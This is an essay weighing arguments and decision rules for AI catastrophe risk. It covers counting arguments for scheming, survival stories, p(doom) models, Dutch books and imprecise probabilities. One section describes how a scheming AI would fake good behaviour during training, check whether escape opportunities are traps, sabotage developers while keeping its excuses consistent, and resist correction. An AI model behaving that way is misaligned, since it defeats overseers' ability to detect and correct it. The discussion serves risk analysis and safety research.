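Suppose a network's parameters consist of 1,000 bits, each 0 or 1. Memorising the training data fixes 600 of them and leaves 400 that can take any value, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorise the data. A short rule for addition fixes only 100, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings add correctly, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many. If we give every setting equal weight, we should therefore expect the network to generalise, as real networks do.

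Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, points out that counting settings is much the same as favouring simple rules, since a simple rule leaves more bits free. He thinks this still favours unintended goals, because a network that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory needs a shorter description than one whose goal has to be helpfulness.

Hubinger's correction answers the parody, but it does not show that scheming is likely, and Hubinger does not claim to have a watertight argument that deception is likely. Belrose replied that the claim that more settings produce schemers than honest systems is factual and could easily be false. The answer in the invented example came from the numbers 600 and 100, but nobody has counted the settings that produce scheming and honesty in a real network.

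One commenter on the essay complained that Belrose and Pope had quoted the strict argument, which Carlsmith does not endorse. But Belrose and Pope also discuss the hazy argument, and parody it by saying that there are "lots of ways" for a network to overfit, so overfitting should have had substantial weight. Carlsmith accepts this conclusion and denies that it is embarrassing. He thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in, and Belrose and Pope themselves note that many researchers did.

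He uses Bob again to explain why one count's failure is weak evidence that another will fail. Suppose the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob spent last weekend playing golf. Counting places would have led us to predict, wrongly, that he went to the cinema. But we can't infer from this what he likes to eat. We could infer more if he had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants. Applying this to AI requires identifying what training favours when it produces networks that generalise, and then showing that schemers lack it. A schemer isn't obviously like an overfitted network, because it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

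I think the parody therefore supports less than its authors draw from it.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", mainly because they find the arguments for it lacking. But rejecting a bad argument leaves people with the credence they had before hearing it, which may not be close to zero. To justify 0.1%, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training works against schemers, which their essay covers only briefly.

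The difference between these estimates changes whether building now or delaying is better in the three-option table. Suppose for simplicity that scheming is the only danger, that every schemer causes a catastrophe, and that preparation always prevents scheming. If the probability of scheming is s, building now is worth 100(1 − s) − 400s = 100 − 500s, while delay is worth 80 whatever s is. Building now is better only if s is below 4%. Building now is worth −25 at Carlsmith's 25% and 99.5 at Belrose and Pope's 0.1%.

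Neither side makes those assumptions. Carlsmith's 25% is not a probability of catastrophe, since schemers may fail and systems that don't scheme can also be dangerous. He thinks developers may be able to lower the risk in fairly simple ways, such as training on shorter tasks. The column "safe only with preparation" is meant for cases like that.

### Whether friendly goals are rare however one counts

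In May 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. A "random" goal, like a "random" chord of a circle, has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is chosen. The post compared choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and dangerous goals may likewise seem to make up most possible goals only because of how someone has counted them.

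A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space of possible goals under almost any way of dividing it, unless someone designs the division to favor them. This is a better argument than a single count, because if every reasonable division gave friendly goals a tiny share, nobody would need to choose between divisions. In Bertrand's problem the choice matters because the three methods give different answers.

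The post's author replied that this is a count of ways of counting, so it has the same weakness, and gave a more useful example. Only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could build an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Someone who knew only this would expect intelligent animals to have no legs. Legs are common because evolution favoured them, and nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up training that favours AI systems that don't kill people.

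The example is meant to show that friendly goals may be rare without this settling much. Rarity makes a friendly system very unlikely to arise by chance, but developers do not set parameters by chance. The commenter largely agreed. He guessed offhand that a random superintelligent network has an astronomically small chance of being friendly, one that began by learning from human text has perhaps a 20% chance, and one that has had further training has perhaps 50%. Almost all of the change comes from beliefs about training. The author accepted that a count provides some evidence, though less the further it is from how developers actually train systems.

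### What training favours

Carlsmith says that good evidence about training would make counting possible goals largely unnecessary. He examines some reasons to think training is less likely to produce schemers. Until a system understands that it is in training, it has no reason to fake good behaviour. A long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice reward will therefore lower its score, and training will push against that goal.

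Scheming also takes extra thought. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and then keep checking whether an apparent chance to escape is real or a trap. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to keep its excuses consistent. All this could lower its score, and developers might increase this effect by putting systems under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

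However, schemers can have simpler goals, and training may favour simplicity. To estimate how large this advantage could be, Carlsmith supposes that a network has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so if each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion in a network with a trillion parameters. He guesses that the disadvantage from the extra reasoning is substantially larger, although both effects could be too small to matter beside everything else that shapes a network.

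Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. But a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. They also observe that the language area of a person's brain does not secretly pursue its own aims. This is weaker evidence, because whole people do scheme, and the AI systems at issue would plan and act much more like a whole person than like one brain area.

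Experiments can show which goals a system picks up. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay describes one by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. Counting possible goals gives no reason to expect such an easy fix, because an enormous number of strange goals would fit the new set of training levels as well as coin collecting does.

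The experiment confirms that training can produce an unintended goal. But a single failure rate would mean little, because a small change to the training levels greatly changed how often the system failed. The game-playing system was also not a schemer, since it had no understanding of its training. It learned the unintended goal from levels in which both goals led to the same behavior.

Byrnes thinks the coin experiment has limited implications for more capable systems, because a system that understood its training would collect the coin wherever it was, whatever its long-term goal. Moving the coin would then neither expose that goal nor correct it. If such systems rarely misbehave in tests, they may have the intended goals, or they may recognise the tests. Carlsmith recommends research that includes developing better tools for examining what happens inside networks and setting traps that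 offer a system an apparent chance to escape. A system that takes the chance is clearly unsafe, but one that refuses may have noticed the trap.

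## Weighting outcomes by their probability

Counting the possible cases doesn't show how likely each one is, but people can estimate that from other things they know. In the standard method of economics and decision theory, a decision-maker assigns a single credence to each state of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected value. This is hard for someone who feels that they know almost nothing about advanced AI. Defenders of the method give two main arguments for using it anyway, one from betting and one from consistent choice.

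### The Dutch book argument

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the betting argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose the person who was totally uncertain about each column of the three-option table, and gave each a credence of 50%, will buy or sell bets at the prices those credences make fair. A ticket that pays 10 if AI is safe anyway is then worth 5 to them, and so is a ticket for each of the other columns. A bookmaker sells them all three for 15. Exactly one column describes the real world, so only one ticket pays out, and the buyer loses 5 whatever AI turns out to be like.

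If the credences were 20% each, the bookmaker would buy the three tickets instead, paying 6 and being certain to collect 10. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The person avoids this Dutch book only if the three credences add up to 100%, and similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose credences break the other rules of probability.

The argument assumes that the person has a single price for each ticket at which they would either buy or sell it. The bookmaker can't exploit someone who pays no more than 2 for any of these tickets and sells none for less than 7. The argument also assumes that the stakes are small enough that money is worth the same to the person whether they win or lose, and that anyone who would accept each bet separately would accept them all together. Finally, it assumes that someone will be able to collect the winnings, so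 it fails for a ticket that pays only if AI kills everyone, which is worthless however likely that outcome is.

Defenders answer that the argument doesn't depend on meeting a real bookmaker. The three tickets together guarantee a payment of 10, which the person has priced at 15, so they have given the same thing two different values. This is a convincing reason for people with exact credences to make them add up to 100%. It doesn't help anyone choose the credences, since 98%, 1% and 1% add up to 100%, and so do 10%, 10% and 80%.

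### Savage's representation theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, started from choices between actions instead of prices for bets. He listed conditions that a consistent person's preferences should meet. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every state of the world and a value to every result, and took the action with the highest expected value. The preferences determine the probabilities exactly, and they determine the values apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

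One of Savage's conditions is that a person can compare any two actions without going round in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another is the sure-thing principle, under which people choosing between two actions ignore any state in which both have the same result. For example, building now and delaying both come to −400 if AI is unsafe whether it is built now or later, so changing both numbers to −4,000 should not affect which action a person prefers. Savage also required that people like a result equally well in every state, and that the size of a prize doesn't change which event they would rather bet on.

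The sure-thing principle has had critics from the start. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage a pair of choices in which many people prefer a certain fortune to a gamble, and Savage's own answers violated the principle. Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed his answers, but plenty of people stand by theirs after hearing the explanation. For AI, the requirement to be able to compare any two actions is harder to defend than the sure-thing principle. A minister may be unable to say whether delay is better than building now, and that isn't obviously irrational.

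Savage's "value" is measured on whatever scale fits the person's choices, rather than in money or lives, so it already includes their caution. A government that dreads a catastrophe more than the table's −400 reflects can change that figure to −4,000 and still maximise expected value.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a view about morality that would undermine the case for AI risk. Since decision theory supports putting probabilities on uncertain claims, the paper concludes that the view makes a catastrophe less likely but does not eliminate the risk. This conclusion is modest, because almost any large project carries some risk. A government needs to know roughly how large the risk is to choose an action.

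### Thresholds in the three-option table

Let p be the probability of "safe only with preparation" and q the probability of "unsafe either way". The remaining probability, 1 − p − q, belongs to "safe anyway". The expected values are:

- Build now: 100(1 − p − q) − 400(p + q) = 100 − 500(p + q)
- Delay and prepare: 80(1 − q) − 400q = 80 − 480q
- Do not build: 0

Delay beats not building when q is below 1/6, or about 17%. The value of p doesn't affect this comparison, because delay yields 80 whether or not the preparation is necessary.

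Compared with delay, building now gains 20 if AI is safe anyway and loses 480 if it is safe only with preparation. Building now is therefore better than delay when "safe anyway" is more than 24 times as likely as "safe only with preparation", or equivalently when p + 0.04q is below 0.04.

| p | q | Build now | Delay and prepare | Do not build | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 65 | 56 | 0 | Build now |
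| 20% | 5% | −25 | 56 | 0 | Delay and prepare |
| 5% | 20% | −25 | −16 | 0 | Do not build |
| 1% | 18% | 5 | −6 | 0 | Build now |

In the two middle rows, building now carries the same 25% risk of catastrophe, but the best action differs because preparation can remove most of the risk in one and little in the other. The overall probability of disaster is therefore not enough to choose between delaying and not building. In the bottom row, building now is better than waiting despite the 19% risk, because preparation would help in only one case in a hundred and waiting would mostly postpone the benefits.

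A government that refuses to put numbers on p and q must still choose an option. If it delays, it acts as if q were below 1/6 and "safe anyway" were less than 24 times as likely as "safe only with preparation". Defenders of credences conclude that everyone uses weights, so people may as well state them openly for others to criticise.

This is sensible advice, but the argument for it proves less than it seems to. A single choice is consistent with a wide range of weights. It can also reflect different values, since a government that refuses to build may think a catastrophe is much worse than −400. Officials who look only at the worst result in each row will also refuse to build, without having any belief about q.

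### Building a probability from parts

Few people can say directly how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is, so forecasters often split the question and combine the answers. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by asking how humanity could survive. They describe four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
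- Ban, which they call cultural plateau: humanity prohibits the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity.

They look ahead a few thousand years. Their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity is destroyed only if every story fails, so they multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

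If each of four stories has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones fail, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each story a 90% chance gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%. The optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, but gets a probability of doom 6,561 times lower.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that the optimist's numbers are too high, because each story faces serious difficulties. A plateau is less likely because AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, and may speed up its own development. A ban needs agreement between countries that would each gain by breaking it. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. If it left a 0.1% risk of disaster each year, the chance of a disaster within 3,000 years would be about 95%. Even someone who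 gives an 80% chance to a plateau or a ban has to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of succeeding if neither happens, to keep the chance of doom at 5% or less.

Their case against alignment is that powerful AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's, and that power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not have to end in destruction. Nation-states pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often clash, but those facts alone don't show that they will destroy humanity. An argument that they will would also have to explain how, for instance with nuclear weapons.

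Svarc also thinks the usefulness of power is too weak a premise. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he is always better off with more power. To threaten alignment, the argument needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they meant to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail. They add that states deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, and people may be unable to do the same to a vastly more powerful AI. This is a fair reply, but Svarc's objection still affects the total. If someone raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 80% and leaves the other stories at 50%, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 2.5%.

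The total is also hard to use for a decision because it includes the chance of a ban, which governments can choose. A government deciding whether to impose a ban shouldn't count its own possible ban as protection. Without a ban, and with the other stories still at 50% each, the probability of doom is 12.5%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the probability of doom under a given strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall figure.

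### Why the number of stories matters

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that if every story about which nothing is known is given a 50% probability, the probability of doom depends on how many stories are counted. Adding a fifth story, "something else saves us", at 50% halves the probability of doom to 3.1%. If "something else" covers four separate stories, each at 50%, there are eight stories in all and the probability of doom falls to 0.39%.

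Looking more closely at the stories can also raise the estimated probability of doom. Grossi points out that some kinds of oversight use aligned AI to watch other AI, so they can't work once alignment has failed. If these kinds account for half of oversight's probability of success, that probability drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the problem differently. They ask whether AI that can do all economically valuable work will arrive, whether it will take over the most important decisions, and whether its goals will conflict with human flourishing from the start. If its goals are good at first, they ask whether it will fail to correct them when something later goes wrong. Answering 50% every time gives a probability of doom of 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19%. Someone who instead listed four independent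 ways for AI to destroy humanity, and gave each a 50% chance, would get almost 94%.

The problem of partitions arises here too, because the total depends on how many questions people ask and whether they ask about survival or destruction. Splitting a question helps only if people have evidence about the parts.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that unlisted survival stories make their estimate an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare their task to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. A host who has thought of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of what could keep the friend away. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because hosts know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has such experience of civilisations surviving advanced AI.

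Multiplying probabilities can also leave out a route to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying the same factors, such as capability and autonomy, for every kind of catastrophe. People could do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, so we could infer little about the risk of misuse from a low probability of highly autonomous AI.

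### Averaging uncertain estimates

The probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe are themselves uncertain, and Alex Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, entered in a Future Fund contest, shows how much can depend on the way people average them. Bates asked 42 people about six steps, based on an earlier model by Carlsmith. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its answers are now mainly of historical interest, but the question of how to average such probabilities remains.

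Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then modelled the uncertainty in each step and reported a best estimate of 1.6%. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low result whenever any one step is very unlikely, so Bates found that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

The two estimates differ so much because they are different kinds of average. If there are ten equally likely worlds, and AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in nine of them and a 90% risk in the other, then the risk is probably 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is (9 × 1% + 90%)/10 = 9.9%. Bates's best estimate is a geometric mean of the odds. In this example, that mean corresponds to a risk of only about 2%, because it gives the dangerous world much less influence.

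Commenting on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over worlds could serve as a person's probability. Another thought it a good default for combining forecasts by equally well-informed people. It may be reasonable for combining forecasts, but a government that doesn't know which of the ten worlds it is in needs the ordinary average. If it used 2%, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. But Bates was right that a low-risk world can be the most likely one even when the average risk is high, and that it would be very useful to learn which world we are in.

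### How much risk faster growth could justify

Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about whether to build advanced AI, because they assign different payoffs to the possible outcomes. Several models are designed to estimate those payoffs from the value of wealth and longer life.

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considers AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time, keep the wealth they have gained and face no further risk. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level. If growth is g and the annual risk is δ, another year of AI brings a gain of about g in these units and an expected loss of about δv. People should therefore stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 here.

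Jones puts v at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, since extra consumption matters less to them while being alive matters at least as much as before. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, v reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is about 33%.
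- If every doubling only halves the distance to a maximum level of well-being, v reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. They stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

AI is equally productive and equally dangerous in both cases. In the second, well-being is 6 today on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a single gamble with a risk of extinction above 1/7, or about 14%. Longer life changes this, because extra years need not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) summarises Jones's work in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and notes that people should tolerate far more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

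Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion. They ask what a benevolent planner would do if growth could explode only after AI had taken over the most important decisions, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. AI might then cause extinction immediately, or it might do so much later if its goals went wrong and it resisted correction. With risk aversion at a level Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger. If the planner could not eliminate the danger, it might prefer never to develop such AI.

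The planner's preference against building reverses only if well-being rises without limit as people get richer, so that enormous wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would spend a lot on safety. The argument for spending more on safety is stronger than the argument against building because it doesn't depend on whether well-being has a maximum.

Bostrom counts only the remaining years of life of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%.

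This is the break-even point for average lifespan, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk that high. The break-even risk is much lower under other assumptions. If success adds only 20 years, it is 33%. If people give each later year 3% less weight than the one before, the prospect of 1,400 years loses most of its advantage and the break-even risk drops to about 44%. When Bostrom assumes that developers can make AI safer by waiting, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

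The result depends even more on whose lives count. About 170,000 people die every day, so a long delay would greatly harm people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction would also prevent all their lives, and a few years' delay would matter very little by comparison. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this broader view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

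A reader on LessWrong objected that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, but that those interests may be one part of a more plausible view. A calculation limited to them may still describe how some developers think. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

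We can compare these assumptions by treating each as a single choice between building now and never building. If success brings a benefit of 100 and catastrophe a loss of L, building has positive expected value when the probability of catastrophe is below 100/(100 + L).

| Assumption | Loss when the benefit is 100 | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Three-option table | 400 | 20% |
| Jones, no maximum well-being, people 55 times richer | 150 | 40% |
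| Jones, maximum well-being, unlimited wealth | 600 | 14% |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life instead of 40 | 200 | 33% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 3 | 97% |

The limits for Jones are higher than his 33% and 4% because they apply to an all-or-nothing gamble, whereas people in his model stop when another year of growth is no longer worth its risk. If everyone agreed that building now carried a 25% risk, the first and third rows would favour never building and the other three would favour building.

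### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Counting future generations can make the loss large enough to dominate the calculation. Humanity might last for millions of years, and someone who values all those lives equally could replace −400 in the delay row with −80 billion. Delay then beats not building only if q is below about one in a billion, and nobody can estimate q that precisely.

The same reasoning can also favour building. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that only advanced AI could save humanity from some later disaster. Then not building also carries a tiny probability of the same vast loss, and the decision depends on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger.

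In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him. But if Pascal maximises expected value and his doubt stays fixed however large the reward, the mugger can raise his offer until Pascal ought to hand over the wallet.

One reply is to put a maximum on value, as in Jones's second case. A one-in-a-billion chance can then add at most a billionth of that maximum to the sum. But once a future is close to the maximum, saving billions more people adds almost nothing to its value, which many people find unacceptable.

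Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and men of that age didn't worry about it. But the result of this rule depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Anyone can divide a 1% risk of catastrophe into 200 equally likely kinds of disaster, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and then ignore all of them.

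A person can also become more sceptical as the promised reward grows. A claim to control a trillion lives is less believable than a claim to control a thousand, and if credence falls faster than the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. This is a good answer to the mugger, but it works less well for the long-term future, because the case for a vast future rests on how long the Earth and the Sun will last rather than on a stranger's promise.

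Some philosophers accept that tiny probabilities can decide a choice. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. It seems reasonable to accept a very slightly lower probability of success in exchange for a vastly greater reward. Repeating that trade often enough leads from a certain, modest good to a minute chance of an enormous one. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must therefore refuse at least one of the trades, even though each seems reasonable.

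The case for caution about AI doesn't have to rely on such gambles. Carlsmith used the six-step model that Bates later adapted to put the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and he afterwards raised this to about 10%. These figures, like the 6.25% from four even chances, are much larger than many risks that people insure against, and a catastrophe would kill or disempower the eight billion people now alive. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* disputes whether any such figures deserve this much trust, but that objection is separate from the one about letting tiny probabilities decide. The mugging objection applies mainly to people who put the risk at one in a million or less and still want it to determine what everyone does.

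## Using a range of probabilities when good and bad effects are hard to compare

Delay beats not building in the three-option table only if "unsafe either way" has a probability below about 17%. Suppose a minister's advisers put that probability between 1% and 20% and can't honestly narrow it down. To maximise expected value, the minister would still have to pick one number. Supporters of imprecise probability would keep the whole range, because anyone who picks one number claims to know more than the advisers do.

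### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a set of choices in which many people do not act as if they had exact credences. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets on the color of one marble drawn from the urn, and each bet pays 100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red (30 marbles) | Blue (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
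|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people choose bet I over II, and many choose IV over III. Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV.

No single credence fits both choices. Let b be a person's credence in blue. Preferring I to II requires b to be below 1/3. Bet III wins unless the marble is blue, so its chance of winning is 1 − b. Preferring IV to III requires 1 − b to be below 2/3, so b must be above 1/3. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the marble is yellow, so a person who follows the principle ignores the yellow column. Without that column, the two pairs are identical.

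Ellsberg also used two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the first urn. If they had exact credences, they would have to consider red and black each less than 50% likely to be drawn from the second urn, so the two probabilities would add up to less than 100%.

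According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), these preferences are common in experiments but far from universal, and some studies have found them to be rarer than people usually assume. They may also come from a suspicion that people bring to the laboratory, since elsewhere a stranger who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may well know what is in it. So the experiments don't prove that people's credences are ranges, but they do show that people aren't choosing like someone who has an exact credence and can't identify it, because such a person would still choose as some exact credence recommends.

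### Why weak evidence might call for a range

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) illustrates the case for using a range of probabilities, although he rejects it. A stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Someone who has tossed a bent coin thousands of times and seen 83% heads should be about 83% confident of heads on the next toss. But if they are asked how likely the next thing from the bag is to be toothpaste, 18%, 54% and 91% all look equally arbitrary. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't favour any one number.

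The principle of indifference would give toothpaste a probability of 50%, the same as heads on a fair coin, even though people know a great deal about fair coins and almost nothing about the bag. A person with imprecise probabilities can represent this difference by giving heads exactly 50% and toothpaste a range, such as 10% to 80%.

Philosophers often picture such a person's beliefs as a committee. Each member has exact credences that fit the evidence and updates them in the ordinary way, but the members disagree with one another. The person prefers one action to another if the whole committee does. When the committee splits, the person has no preference, which is different from thinking the two actions equally good. A small improvement to delay, say from 80 to 81 in the good states, would settle the choice for a minister who thought delay and building now were exactly equal, but not for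 one whose committee disagreed widely.

If the committee includes every possible opinion, it will never learn. Suppose its members' credences that AI is safe anyway run from 0% to 100%, and an experiment gives a result that is 20 times as likely if AI is safe anyway as if it is not. The members at 0% and 100% don't move, and the others still fill the gap between them, so the range remains 0% to 100%. If the range had started at 1% to 99%, the same result would have moved it to between about 17% and 99.95%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance stays there, and recommended starting with slightly less.

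There is no generally accepted method for deciding how wide the range should be. One proposal is to include every chance that the evidence leaves open. Andreas Mogensen (2019) repeats a counterexample to it in *Maximal cluelessness*. Someone draws a coin from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, so the proposal gives a very wide range, yet the right credence in heads is plainly one half. The range of 1% to 20% for the minister is therefore a judgment, and advisers could reasonably disagree about it.

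### Three rules for choosing with a range

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), set out the most cautious of the well-known rules. For each action, a person finds the lowest expected value that any set of probabilities in the range gives it, then chooses the action for which this value is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to a game in which nature picks the probabilities to minimize the player's expected gain.

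Gilboa and Schmeidler derived both this rule and one particular set of probabilities from conditions on people's preferences, as Savage had done for exact credences. In the standard theory, if a person prefers f to g, then they also prefer a lottery between f and any third option to the same lottery between g and that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's important change is to require this only when the third option has the same result in every state.

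Their rule leads to the choices people commonly make between Ellsberg's bets, which are bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. Bet I has an expected value of 33 whatever the urn contains, while bet II's could be as low as 0. Bet IV has an expected value of 67, while bet III's could be as low as 33. Maximin, which ignores probabilities, cannot rank the bets because the worst payoff of each is 0.

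The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility. An action passes if at least one member of the committee gives it the highest expected value of all the available actions. Levi then allowed people to use their other values to choose among the actions that pass.

Maximality is looser still. It excludes an action only if every member of the committee thinks the same alternative is better. E-admissibility and maximality always allow the same actions when there are only two to choose from, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose a government can spend its safety budget on preventing misuse of AI or on preventing loss of control, and has no idea which is the real danger. Spending on the right one is worth 100 and on the wrong one 0. A third plan does a little of both and is worth 40 either way.

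No committee member thinks the third plan is best, because one of the two specialised plans has an expected value of at least 50 whatever the probability of misuse. The third plan therefore fails E-admissibility. It passes maximality, because members who expect misuse prefer it to preparing for loss of control, and those who expect loss of control prefer it to preparing for misuse. Maxmin expected utility allows only the third plan, because each specialised plan might be worth nothing.

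Mogensen objects that maximality can allow an action that no exact credence would support. His objection to E-admissibility is different. The rule would allow the third plan if the government's only alternative were one of the specialised plans, but it excludes the third plan when both are available, even though neither is better than it on every view. He objects to maxmin expected utility because it requires people to act as if the gloomiest estimate of each action were correct, when reason at most permits such pessimism. He favours maximality in the end, but claims only that nobody has ruled it out.

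### The three-option table with ranges

As before, p is the probability of "safe only with preparation" and q is the probability of "unsafe either way". Suppose each could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Building now is worth 100 − 500(p + q), and delaying is worth 80 − 480q.

| | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | A case in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −100 | 90 | p = 1%, q = 1% |
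| Delay and prepare | −16 | 75.2 | p = 20%, q = 1% |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | p = 20%, q = 20% |

Each action is best for some pair of probabilities in the range, so E-admissibility and maximality permit all three. Under maxmin expected utility, the minister should not build, because the lowest expected utility of not building is 0, compared with −16 and −100 for the other two actions.

Now suppose new evidence convinces the advisers that q is at most 10%. Delay is then worth at least 32, so it is better than not building, whatever the exact values of p and q. All three rules therefore exclude not building. Maxmin expected utility selects delay, because building now could still be worth −50. The other two rules permit both delay and building now.

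If the advisers also learn that p is at least 4%, delay is better than building now for every remaining pair of probabilities, and all three rules select it. The two ranges still overlap, since building now is worth between −50 and 75 and delay between 32 and 75.2. A rule called interval dominance compares only the ranges, so it would leave the choice open. It discards information, because the 75 for building now and the 32 for delay come from different values of q.

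### A slowdown whose sign is unknown

The table assumes that only one government decides. When others are also building advanced AI, people may be unable to tell whether an action makes catastrophe more or less likely. A national slowdown would give a country's developers time to make their systems safer, but it could also let a less careful rival build advanced AI first.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sign can change. Without a slowdown, a country's own developers have an 80% chance of being first, and their system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A slowdown reduces the chance of a catastrophe from their system to 5%, but it also reduces their chance of being first to 50%. Let k be the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if the rival is first.

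- Without a slowdown, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2k.
- With a slowdown, the total risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5k.

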